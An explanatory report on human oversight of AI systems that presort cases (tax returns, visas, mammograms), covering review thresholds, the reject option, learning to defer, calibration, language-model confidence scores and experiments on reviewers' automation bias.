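# Judging human oversight when AI presorts cases and people check only some of them

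## What presorting is, and the degrees of human oversight

Many organisations receive more cases than their staff can examine closely, such as scans at hospitals, returns at tax offices, visa applications at immigration authorities and job applications at employers. One way to cope is presorting, in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system divides incoming cases into those a person will review and those the organisation handles without that review. The organisation usually still wants, or has a duty, to keep people in control of the results through human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate human activity to monitor an AI system and intervene where necessary, to reduce the risks of using it. Presorting makes this harder because people see only some of what they are supposed to oversee, and the system they are overseeing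 has selected what they see.

For example, when a tax return arrives, the system reads the figures and computes a score, say between 0 and 1, for how likely the return is to contain an error. The tax office has set a threshold, the score at which a case changes from passed to flagged. Suppose the threshold is 0.30. A return that scores 0.41 is flagged and joins the queue of an officer, who accepts it, corrects it or asks the taxpayer for receipts. A return that scores 0.12 is passed. The computer issues the assessment and the taxpayer receives the refund without any official having read the return, so any error in it goes uncorrected.

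The score and the threshold together determine how much of the work people see, and small technical choices can change that share greatly. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) ran one language model in eight configurations over the same 1,200 parliamentary questions. Depending on the configuration, a single cut-off would have sent between 0.9% and 41.0% of the outputs to a reviewer.

### Who bears the cost of a miss

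Presorting is meant to bring certain cases, called target cases, to a person's attention. Examples are a scan that shows a cancer, an incorrect tax return, and a job application that an employer wrongly rejects. A miss is a target case among the passed cases. Who a miss harms depends on what passing means in that system, and passing is not necessarily a good outcome for the person whose case it is.

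Some systems approve certain cases automatically and send only the rest to officials. One is the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), the EU's scheme for travellers who need no visa. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) explains that, under its founding regulation, ETIAS checks each application against databases, a watchlist and a set of risk indicators. If nothing matches, the traveller receives the authorisation automatically. If there is a match, officials of the responsible member state decide manually. The Norwegian Directorate of Immigration follows the same principle for family immigration and citizenship, where the computer can approve an application but only a caseworker can refuse one. When such a system misses a case, it approves someone whom an official would have stopped. The public bears that risk, and the applicant has no reason to complain.

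An employer's screening tool can instead send the highest-scoring applications to a recruiter and reject the rest, so that the passed cases are the rejected ones. A miss is then a suitable applicant whom nobody considered, and the applicant bears the harm, usually without knowing that no one read the application. In cancer screening, the passed case receives an all-clear, which looks favourable, and the patient suffers the harm of a miss when the disease appears later. An organisation that relies on complaints to find its errors will therefore learn of some wrongful rejections, almost no wrongful approvals, and missed cancers only after a delay.

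Being flagged also burdens people. In 2019 the UK Home Office began sorting couples who register to marry into green and red categories to detect sham marriages. Palmiotto reports that a high-risk rating could lead to interviews, house visits or a delay of up to seventy days. Flagged couples had to go through this even if their marriages were genuine.

### Three degrees of oversight

The clearest way to tell how far people oversee such an arrangement is to ask what happens to a case with a low score.

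Under **full review**, a person examines every case before its outcome takes effect. The score may set the order of the queue or appear beside the file, but it doesn't exempt any case from review. For example, the EU's Visa Information System screens applicants with an automated risk assessment, but the law requires a caseworker to process every application.

Under **selective review with spot checks**, people examine all flagged cases and a random sample of the passed ones. A low-scoring case will probably get its outcome without anyone reading it, but it has a known chance of being read. If the organisation samples 5% of passed cases, that chance is one in twenty.

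Under **minimal oversight**, outputs take effect without anyone examining individual cases. Staff may still watch totals, such as the number of approvals per day, and repair the system when it breaks down.

A fairly natural arrangement seems to fall between the last two. Staff examine every flagged case carefully, but nobody ever samples the passed ones. Oversight of the passed cases is then minimal, however well staff handle the flagged ones. *Is That Your Final Decision?*, an article on the EU's data protection rules for automated decisions, lists this as one complication of decision-making in several stages, where automation can be selective, meaning complete for some of the people concerned "despite generally adequate human input" overall.

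It can also be unclear whether a system counts as full review. Between 2015 and 2020, the Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk classes, partly by nationality, and officers scrutinised some classes more closely than others. When campaigners challenged the tool in court, the department answered that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". An officer did decide every application, so this was formally full review. Yet applications from certain nationalities took longer and were refused more often, according to Palmiotto. If a risk rating determines how closely officers examine each case, they can decide some cases with very little scrutiny.

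### Ten thousand cases

An invented example puts numbers to these arrangements. An office receives 10,000 cases, and 500 of them are target cases. The AI system flags 2,000 cases and passes 8,000. Prevalence is the share of target cases in a given group, and the sorting changes it sharply:

| Group | Cases | Target cases | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All incoming cases | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |
| Flagged cases | 2,000 | 450 | 22.5% |
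| Passed cases | 8,000 | 50 | 0.625% |

Sensitivity is the share of all target cases that the presorting flags, here 450 of 500, or 90%. The miss rate among passed cases is the share of passed cases that are target cases, here 50 of 8,000, or 0.625%. Statisticians call this miss rate the false omission rate, and lawyers who use software to search large document collections call it elusion.

Both figures describe the same 50 missed cases, but they leave very different impressions. An office could truthfully announce that only one in 160 passed cases is a target case, even though one in ten target cases goes through unseen. The miss rate looks small partly because target cases are rare. If the office had passed all 10,000 cases without sorting them, its miss rate would still have been only 5%.

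The 2,000 flagged cases now go to reviewers, who will not recognise every target case in front of them. The share they do recognise is their catch rate. At a catch rate of 80% they find 360 of the 450, so the whole arrangement finds 360 of the original 500:

0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72, or 72%.

It loses 140 target cases. Fifty never reach a reviewer, and reviewers see the other 90 but miss them. Better reviewers could recover some of those 90, but even perfect reviewers could not find more than 90% of all target cases, because they would never see the first 50.

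With the same catch rate as selective review, full review would find 400 target cases, or 80%, but would require five times as much reading. If the heavier load and the long runs of ordinary cases lowered the catch rate below 72%, full review would find fewer target cases than selective review does.

Under minimal oversight, the system's classification would take effect, and the office would treat all 2,000 high-scoring cases as target cases. These would include 450 real target cases, more than the reviewers find, and 1,550 cases with nothing wrong in them. Such errors may be tolerable if the consequence is a second scan, but they are much harder to defend if it is a refused visa. Clearing those 1,550 cases is also part of the reviewers' work, which the 72% figure does not reflect.

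### Why "human in the loop" does not tell them apart

Organisations often describe their arrangements as "human in the loop" or "human on the loop"; the second suggests a supervisor watching from outside. Neither phrase specifies what happens to a passed case, and writers use them inconsistently.

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, match each phrase to a level of risk and give an example of each from clinical trials. In the human-in-the-loop example, a researcher reviews the participants an AI system has selected for a trial. In the human-on-the-loop example, a person supervises a system that processes reports of non-serious side effects, completes most of them alone and flags the ones it cannot handle. The second example is clearly presorting. The first may be too, because if the researcher sees only the selected candidates, the people the system screened out are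 passed cases that no human reviews.

Official policy does not settle the matter either. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms (2021)*, a survey of legislation and guidance, finds three approaches to human oversight and ranks them by how demanding they are. A rule can require a great deal of the person who reviews a case without specifying how many cases reach that person.

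Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose defining "in the loop" and "on the loop" by the human's causal role rather than by spatial position. On their definition, a human is in the loop if the process cannot produce an outcome without that human's contribution, a constitutive role they compare to a gate. A human is on the loop if the process produces its outcome by default but the human can prevent or change it, a corrective role they compare to a switch. A mandatory sign-off is a gate, however routinely the person signs. A period in which someone may veto the outcome is a switch, because the outcome takes effect if nobody objects. An organisation can test its own queue by leaving a flagged case unopened and seeing whether an outcome follows anyway.

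Baum and Laux point out that the answer depends on where one draws the boundary of the process. If the process is the handling of one flagged tax return, the return has to wait for an officer. If it is the handling of one passed return, no officer is needed. If it is the entire intake, neither definition fits well, because only the flagged returns wait for an officer. In the invented example, "we have a human in the loop" is true of 2,000 cases, but an outsider will probably take it to cover all 10,000.

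### Deciding and correcting

Laux had earlier made a related distinction between two degrees of overseer. First-degree overseers can change a decision while it is being made, so the initial outcome might have been different without them. Second-degree overseers audit, read system logs or hear appeals, and can only correct or reverse an outcome that already exists. Full review, selective review and minimal oversight may each involve overseers of both degrees, because the degrees describe a person's position rather than the whole arrangement.

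The reviewer of flagged cases is a first-degree overseer in Laux's terms and a gate in the later terms, because the outcome waits for that person's judgement. If flagged cases go through automatically after a deadline, the reviewer is still a first-degree overseer but is a switch rather than a gate.

The degree of oversight a spot check provides depends on its timing. Suppose the tax office holds each day's passed returns overnight and an inspector reads a sample before the assessments go out. This is first-degree oversight, because the inspector can still change the outcome of a sampled return. Baum and Laux call this "synchronous with latency", meaning that the review takes time but comes before the outcome takes effect. If a sampled return cannot go out without the inspector's approval, the inspector is a gate for that return. If the inspector instead draws the sample a month later, the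 oversight is second-degree and asynchronous. The office may be able to reopen the sampled returns, but the check mainly affects future cases, through a new threshold or a retrained model.

Even an early spot check catches few missed cases directly. A 5% sample of the 8,000 passed cases contains 400 cases, including on average two or three of the 50 missed target cases. The check is useful mostly for what reviewers can infer from it about the 7,600 cases that nobody opened.

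Reviewing flagged cases may not count as oversight in the literature, which uses the term more strictly than everyday speech does. Baum and Laux hold that an overseer, in that role, stands outside the process that produces the decision. In their view, a person whose approval the process needs is part of that process, and a person who approves everything without judgement is not overseeing anything. Gaube and colleagues similarly separate a task from its oversight. In their example of a tool that looks for bleeding in head scans, the radiologists who review the tool's flags are carrying out the task. A senior radiologist who audits decisions and safety officers who watch for a gradual decline in the tool's performance provide the oversight.

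But they allow one person to hold both roles, and they count a radiologist who corrects a single AI output as exercising oversight in real time. This seems the more reasonable view of a reviewer who rejects a mistaken flag, since that person has corrected an error by the system.

But reviewers who see only flagged cases can correct the system's false alarms, not its misses. An officer who has found 360 wrong returns in a queue of 2,000 cannot tell whether the 8,000 the system passed contain 50 more or 500 unless someone opens some of those too.

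## How the AI decides which cases a person sees

A presorting system's routing rule compares each case's score with the threshold to determine whether the case enters a reviewer's queue. If reviewers work through the queue from the highest score down, the score also determines how long a flagged case waits.

The score can measure different things. At the tax office it estimates how likely a return is to contain an error, and the office flags high scores. Other systems label each case, for example as "malignant" or "benign", estimate how likely the label is to be correct, and flag the cases where this confidence is low. Suppose a model labels a scan malignant with 99% confidence. A rule that flags probable cancers would send the scan to a doctor, but a rule that flags doubtful labels would not. Staff who review all the uncertain cases may therefore never see some of the most serious ones.

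Researchers developed most of the theory for confidence in a label. It also applies to the tax office if we treat passing a return as labelling it "no error". That label is wrong whenever the return is a target case.

### The reject option

The theory goes back to machine character recognition, which Chow (1957) treated as a problem of statistical inference. The designer assigns weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. A rejection is a character the machine declines to identify. In presorting, it means handing the case to a person, not refusing an application. Chow worked out the tradeoff between errors and rejections in 1970, and researchers now call the idea the reject option.

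Suppose an error costs 1 and handing a case over costs c. If the machine keeps the case x, its expected cost is the probability that its best label is wrong. Handing the case over costs c for certain. The machine should therefore hand it over when

1 − P(best label is correct | x) > c.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through an example with two labels and c = 0.2. The machine answers "positive" if the probability of a positive is above 0.8, answers "negative" if it is below 0.2, and hands over everything in between. A probability of 0.88 leads to the same answer as 0.96, so the machine only has to place each case on the correct side of each threshold.

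In practice different errors have different costs. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, state the rule for any set of costs: find the label with the lowest expected cost, and hand the case over if even that exceeds the cost of review. For a tax office that can only pass or flag a return, let L be the cost of missing an error, c the cost of reading a return and p the probability that the return is wrong. The office should flag the return if

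p × L > c, which is the same as p > c / L.

A threshold of 0.30 is therefore right if reading a return costs 30% as much as missing an error. An office that thinks missing an error costs twenty times as much as reading a return should flag every return that scores above 0.05.

This calculation assumes that every review costs the same and that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they recognise only 80%, each review prevents less harm, and the threshold should rise from 0.30 to 0.375. The calculation also assumes that the probabilities are correct, but a real system estimates them from past data. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when those estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

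### Moving the threshold

Few hospitals could put a price on a missed cancer in the same units as an hour of a radiologist's time. Selective prediction avoids the need for a price by describing a routing rule with two quantities that an organisation can measure. Coverage is the share of cases the system handles alone, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases:

coverage = P(system keeps the case)

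selective risk = P(label is wrong | system keeps the case)

"Coverage" can mislead in a discussion of oversight because it refers to the share of cases that people do not see. If passing a case means treating it as free of problems, selective risk is the share of passed cases that do have problems.

In the 10,000-case example, the office flagged 2,000 cases. If it raises the threshold and flags only 1,000, reviewers receive 380 target cases and the other 120 are among the 9,000 passed cases.

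| Cases flagged | Coverage | Target cases flagged | Target cases missed | Sensitivity | Miss rate among passed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 80% | 450 | 50 | 90% | 0.625% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 380 | 120 | 76% | 1.33% |
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 500 | 0% | 5% |

Plotting the last column against coverage gives three points on a risk-coverage curve. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) plots the full curve for a system that classifies cervical smears. Each point shows the error rate among a given share of the predictions, starting with the most confident, and the shares range from a single prediction to the whole set.

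Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, where a smaller area is better. Franc and colleagues show that this area is the expected error rate if the coverage were picked at random. No office picks its coverage that way, so an office should ask for the error rate at the coverage it uses.

The table also shows that further reviews find fewer target cases. The first 1,000 flagged cases contain 380 target cases, and the next 1,000 contain only 70. Chow proved a general version of this result, which *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates. Under the optimal rule, the slope of the curve of errors against rejections equals the threshold. At a threshold of 0.05, reading another hundred cases from just below the threshold would find about five target cases. An office can use that figure to judge whether reading a few more cases is worth the effort.

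### When staff capacity sets the threshold

Franc and colleagues compare three ways of setting a threshold. An organisation can assign a penalty to each review, as Chow did. It can cap selective risk and automate as many cases as the cap allows. Or it can fix the coverage and minimise the error rate at that coverage. They prove that, if the true probabilities are known, all three lead to the same kind of rule, which ranks cases by expected error and cuts the ranking at some point.

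For oversight, it matters which number the organisation chose and which ones followed from it. When an organisation sets a limit on risk, it decides how many misses are acceptable, and the workload follows from that. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) takes this approach, and its central problem is finding a threshold that respects a risk limit while the model still answers as many queries as possible. Fixing the coverage reverses this order. An office with staff to read 1,000 cases takes the thousandth-highest score as its threshold, and 120 misses follow without anyone there having considered that number.

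The number of missed cases can also change without any change to the software. If a budget cut reduces the number of cases the office can read from 2,000 to 1,000, misses rise from 50 to 120. Or suppose intake grows to 20,000 cases with the same mix as before, and staff can still read only 2,000. The office now flags the top 10% of cases instead of the top 20%, so it catches 760 of 1,000 target cases and misses 240, almost five times the original 50.

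A fixed threshold would keep the miss rate steady in these situations, but the queue would grow. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies this problem mathematically for language models that can pass cases to experts. Because the experts' time is limited, the downside of handing over one more case depends on how many are already waiting. Under a rule that accounts for this, a case that would reach an expert on a quiet day might pass without review on a busy one. That would be efficient, but it would be hard to justify to the person the case affects.

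In the same model, the system receives the right answer only for cases an expert has finished reviewing. A system that uses such feedback to adjust its own threshold gets no correction for the cases it passes without review, unless someone checks a sample of them.

### Calibration and confident errors

All of these rules depend on what the score means. A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency, so that one in ten returns with a score of 0.10 contains an error. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) stress that calibration is a property of group averages and depends on how finely the cases are divided into groups. In the weakest case, there is only one group. A system that gave all 10,000 cases in the example a score of 0.05 would then be calibrated, since 5% of them are target cases, but it could not sort them.

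Coarse groups can also hide misses that are concentrated in one subgroup. Suppose 1,000 returns receive a score of 0.10 and 100 of them are wrong, as the score predicts. Employees filed 800 of the returns, with 20 errors, and self-employed people filed the other 200, with 80 errors. With a threshold of 0.30, all 1,000 pass without an officer's check. If the system had scored the two groups separately, the self-employed returns would have received 0.40 and gone to an officer. Reporting that the score is "well calibrated" would be accurate but would not show these 80 misses.

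Even with fine groups, calibration does not remove confident errors. Among 1,000 cases with a calibrated score of 0.01, about ten are target cases, and nearly any practical threshold would let them through without human review. A poorly calibrated system does worse, because the labels it gives with 0.98 confidence may be wrong far more often than one time in fifty. A rule based on confidence can only catch errors made with low confidence. To catch the rest, the office would have to move the threshold until people read almost everything.

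Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish two kinds of cases that a model may get wrong, ambiguous and novel. The distinction helps explain which errors go unreviewed. In an ambiguous case, the available information does not settle the answer, or the model is too simple to represent the true pattern. Confidence scores can flag many of these cases because the model gives the competing labels similar probabilities. A novel case is unlike anything in the training data. It may come from a broken sensor, a gradual change in the population, or a deliberate attempt to mislead the model. The model has to extrapolate, and its confidence may remain high.

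One remedy is a separate filter that compares each case with the training data and flags unfamiliar ones before the model labels them. Hendrickx and colleagues note that such a filter is built without information about the model's mistakes, so it often performs worse than a rule that uses this information. A new kind of tax fraud that produces ordinary-looking returns could get past both the filter and the confidence rule.

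### Learning to defer

The reject option does not account for who receives the case. In *AI, Meet Human*, a survey of systems that combine people and machines, Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024) point out that an expert may struggle with the same cases as the machine. Learning to defer is meant to solve this by also estimating how well the human would do. Madras and colleagues set out an early version in *Predict Responsibly* (2017) and, according to Punzi and colleagues, showed that the reject option is the special case of learning to defer in which every handover carries the same penalty.

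During training, the system pays for the machine's error on each case it keeps and for the human's error on each case it defers. It searches for the combination of labels and handovers with the lowest total. If all errors cost the same, the best rule is to defer when

P(human is correct | x) > P(machine's best label is correct | x).

Learning to defer can reverse the choice that a confidence rule would make. Suppose the machine is 90% likely to be right about one type of return and officers are right 95% of the time. For another type, the machine is 60% likely to be right and officers 55%. A confidence rule with a cut-off of 0.80 leaves the first type to the machine and flags the second for officers. Learning to defer flags the first type and leaves the second to the machine, because it compares the machine's accuracy with the officers'.

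Punzi and colleagues describe a simple way to build such a system, which Raghu and colleagues proposed. One model predicts the label, and another predicts from past decisions whether the human will be correct. If staff can take only a limited number of cases, the system sends them the cases where the human's expected advantage is largest. Other methods train both parts together, which can perform better in principle, but separate training seems to work better when people have labelled only a small part of the data.

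Either way, the developer needs a record of human decisions on cases with known correct answers, and has to assume that reviewers will keep performing as they did then. Many offices have no such record, since only an audit or a later event shows whether an officer's past decision was right.

A deeper difficulty is that the human may have information the machine lacks. An officer may know that a local firm closed in March, or find a letter in the paper file. Nalisnick and colleagues show that the routing rule must then rely on the human's average performance across cases that look identical to the machine. Suppose the machine is right on 85% of a certain type of return. The officer is always right when the file contains a useful letter, which happens in 40% of cases, and right 70% of the time otherwise. Her average is 82%, so the system never defers these returns to her. If it could tell which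 files held a useful letter, deferring only those would raise joint accuracy from 85% to 91%.

Nalisnick and colleagues also note that a rule precise enough to find every case where the human does better would contain much of her expertise, so she might no longer be needed. Their results on delegation are mainly theoretical, and they assume that both the human and the machine are calibrated, which favors the system.

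Learning to defer also has a narrower aim than oversight. It minimises the combined errors of the human and the machine, so people don't see any type of case on which the machine is more accurate on average. An office that wants a person to read every refusal, however accurate the system is, has to add that as a separate requirement.

### Scores from language models

Researchers now apply the same framework to large language models. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses the definitions of coverage and selective risk given above. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the work from Chow onwards and cites a 2025 synthesis by Wen and colleagues, who emphasise that technical measures alone cannot show whether a model abstains appropriately. The evaluation must also consider what users value and where the organisation deploys the model.

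The best source for the score is less obvious with a language model. A developer can read the probability the model gives to a word in its answer, ask it to state its confidence, or run it several times and count how often the answers agree. Yorke cites Kim and Kang (2026), who show that comparisons of confidence can change with the method of measurement even when the answers stay the same. She also cites Sun and colleagues (2026), who distinguish how well a score ranks cases from how many usable thresholds it offers. If a model only reports 80%, 90% or 95%, for example, an office may be able to flag 300 cases or 3,000 but not 1,000. Under the optimal rule of Franc and colleagues, chance would determine which of several equally scored cases a person reads.

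Yorke's experiment, in which flag rates ran from 0.9% to 41.0%, shows how much the source of the score can matter. She used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers between 1997 and 2008 into 21 policy topics. Human coders had already labelled the questions for a research project. She tested eight configurations, which differed in details such as whether the prompt contained examples or stated the historical period, and whether the model wrote out its reasoning before giving a label.

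The accuracy of the eight configurations, measured against the human labels, ranged from 68.2% to 70.3%, and none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. An office using accuracy, the usual standard, could therefore have picked any of them. But the configurations disagreed on the labels for 291 (24.3%) of the 1,199 questions with complete results.

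Yorke then applied one hypothetical rule to all eight, flagging every output with a score below 0.99. In her default configuration, the rule flagged 36.0% of outputs. Accuracy was 83.6% among the outputs it passed and 69.6% overall, so the flagged outputs were more likely to be wrong. In a configuration that reasoned step by step, the same rule flagged only 0.9% of outputs, and accuracy among those it passed was 68.7%, almost the same as the overall 68.5%.

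These percentages imply that the default configuration would have sent reviewers roughly 240 of the approximately 365 labels that disagreed with the human coding, while the step-by-step configuration would have sent about six of 378.

The score was the highest probability the model gave to any valid topic code at one selected position in its output. When the model writes out its reasoning first, that position may come before the final answer, so the score may have little to do with the label. Yorke therefore does not conclude that reasoning makes models more confident. No one can extract a better score from the raw outputs, because they were lost when the cloud environment storing them was deleted.

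The limitation weakens the experiment as evidence about language models but makes the practical warning more serious. An office with this fault in its software would see a short queue and no error message, and could easily mistake the short queue for a sign that the system was working well.

No reviewers took part, so the experiment shows which outputs would have reached a person but not how many errors that person would have corrected. It also covers only one model and one task, so the size of the range may be different for other systems.

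### Routing by disagreement

An office that distrusts confidence scores could instead run several configurations and flag the cases on which they disagree. In Yorke's data, this rule would flag the 291 questions with conflicting labels and pass the other 908. The human coders disagreed with the unanimous label of all eight configurations on 191 of those 908 questions. The miss rate among passed cases would therefore be 21%, and more than half of the default configuration's disagreements with the human coders would go unreviewed.

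The weakness of this rule is that all eight configurations use the same model. Their errors are not independent, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between eight unrelated experts would be. Rerunning the same configuration is even less informative. When Yorke ran the default five times, only 65 of the 1,200 questions (5.4%) changed label, although about 30% of its labels differed from the human coding.

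Shared errors can also cluster in one category. Of the 480 labels that the eight configurations gave to 60 questions about public lands, 440 disagreed with the human coders. About half of these questions received a unanimous label and would have passed without review. The 40 correct labels could account for at most five unanimously correct questions, so at least 25 of the roughly 30 that passed must have been mislabeled by the human standard. A reviewer who saw only the flagged cases could not have discovered how badly the system handled this topic.

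The human labels are also open to question. In Yorke's example, an MP asked about a women's refuge in financial crisis. The human coders and five configurations filed the question under law and crime, while three configurations filed it under social welfare, which is also reasonable. Some of the 191 unanimous labels may also be defensible, but someone would have to read the questions to find out, and a rule based on disagreement would not select them for review.

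### What official guidance requires of the routing rule

Yorke also reviewed 37 policy documents, 19 from UK bodies and 18 from EU institutions, to see whether they address such problems. Both sets of documents require or recommend testing before use, monitoring afterwards and human review where the stakes are high. Some of the UK guidance addresses routing directly by describing how to send uncertain or sensitive outputs to trained reviewers, and one framework recommends testing the triggers for sending a case to a person.

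Organisations mostly choose their own measures and acceptable levels. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to define metrics and thresholds in advance, but lets them decide which ones suit the purpose. The British government's AI Playbook calls for objective measures but doesn't name a common one. In an example from a UK testing framework, a system passes if reviewers find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. Yorke found no consistent expectation in these documents that organisations report how they obtain the score that triggers review or how the share of flagged cases changes with the configuration. She adds that broader duties may still cover such checks.

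The review examines the contents of documents rather than organisations' practices. Yorke coded the passages herself with AI assistance and reports no measure of agreement with a second coder. As a remedy, she proposes a short record for each system, though nobody has tested this yet. The record would include the exact model version and configuration, any cases excluded from the evaluation, the review rule and the person responsible for it. For a presorting system, it would be more useful if it also gave the share of cases flagged and the date that share was last measured, because changing the prompt can alter the share as much as changing the threshold.

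## How well people judge the cases they are given

Once the routing rule sends a case to the review queue, the outcome depends on the reviewer. The 10,000-case example assumed that reviewers recognise 80% of the target cases they see. In practice, this rate varies a good deal, partly because the AI system affects it.

### How a flag can mislead a reviewer

A reviewer who sees a machine's flag before forming her own judgment may be pulled toward it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. For example, an officer who opens a tax return marked "probable error" may find an ordinary receipt suspicious because of the mark. Anchoring is one source of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence should have prompted doubt. People show this bias when they act on a wrong output and when they overlook a problem the machine did not flag.

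The second kind of error can occur even in a flagged case, because a flag often points to one feature. For example, if the software highlights a taxpayer's travel costs, the officer may check the receipts, find them in order and close the file without noticing undeclared rental income. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes earlier experiments with software that draws a box around suspicious areas of a mammogram. Correct boxes helped people find cancers, but people missed far more cancers when the box marked the wrong area or a cancer had no box.

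A heavy caseload can worsen people's judgement by leaving too little time for each case. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the proportion exceeded 25%. This happened just as often under time pressure, but the experts' estimates then seemed to be further from the truth, though the researchers had too little data to test this formally.

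The effort it takes to disagree also affects how people judge cases. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people recruited online to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company emissions tables. Participants who had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion rejected fewer suggestions and let more wrong ones through. They also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no lower (68%, against 66% for the others). An office creates a similar incentive if officers can confirm a flag with one click but must write a paragraph to clear it.

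The same participants caught 82% of errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. An overall catch rate can therefore hide a type of error that reviewers usually miss.

### Experiments with wrong AI advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for suspicion of cancer, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

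| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These differences are very large, but the suggestions were simulated, as *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out. The experiment therefore measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not how they work with a real product. The figures also compare right suggestions with wrong ones and include no baseline of readings made without suggestions, so some of the gap may reflect help from the right suggestions as well as harm from the wrong ones.

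*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) included such a baseline. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while cameras tracked their eyes.

 

The readers first judged the mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, their median catch rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. On the 14 healthy mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, they correctly cleared 39% with the AI, up from 21% without it.

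The researchers chose the mammograms so that the AI was wrong on 28 of the 60, far more often than readers would expect in practice. Every reader also did the unaided round first, so the order may have affected the results. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports further limits that the researchers acknowledge, including that they used only one vendor's software and that the readers had limited experience with AI.

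Experience seems to help people resist false flags. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, the inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. The very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

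However, agreement with a wrong output does not prove automation bias. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial with 658 cases. The AI prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted observations, and the assisted diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93, the diagnosis made without AI was also wrong, while the other 12 changed from correct to incorrect. People and machines often fail on the same difficult cases, where a reviewer offers little protection even without bias.

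Results outside medicine also vary. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) classed 3.9% of responses from US Military Academy cadets as automation bias, compared with 9.0% of responses from the general public. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker where experts did tasks from their own work, perhaps because online participants have little reason to check carefully. But the mammography experiments show that professional readers can still be strongly affected.

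### When the AI output is withheld

If wrong advice does harm, one remedy is to hide advice that is likely to be wrong and let the person decide. Learning to defer relies on this idea, usually with the assumption that people then perform as they would alone. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states.

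The clinicians chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once. Each handled three cases without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned each clinician to see either all of the AI's predictions or only the correct ones, with a message in place of the wrong ones that the model deferred to the clinician. The results below cover the conditions for which the AI was likely to mislead.

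| Setting | Accuracy | Unneeded treatments | Missed treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| AI prediction shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| AI prediction withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions returned unneeded treatments to their original level, but missed treatments stayed high. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, although everyone in that group had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. In an exploratory comparison, missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had.

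The experiment used written cases, and the researchers chose what to hide based on the known diagnoses, which a working system would not have. Even so, an office should not assume that a catch rate measured without AI will hold when people are told that the system is unsure about a case.

### When target cases are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when they can take as long as they want. Visual search researchers call this the prevalence effect. In a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that Kunar summarises, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

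Kunar describes two explanations that may both apply. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner, so they may never look at the target. They also demand stronger evidence before reporting a target, which reduces false alarms as well as catches.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the effect in a hospital. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists, where about 1% of cases then contained cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one session. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during normal work and 12% in the session. False alarms rose from 20% to 27%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The radiologists knew the later session was a test, so prevalence was not the only thing that changed.

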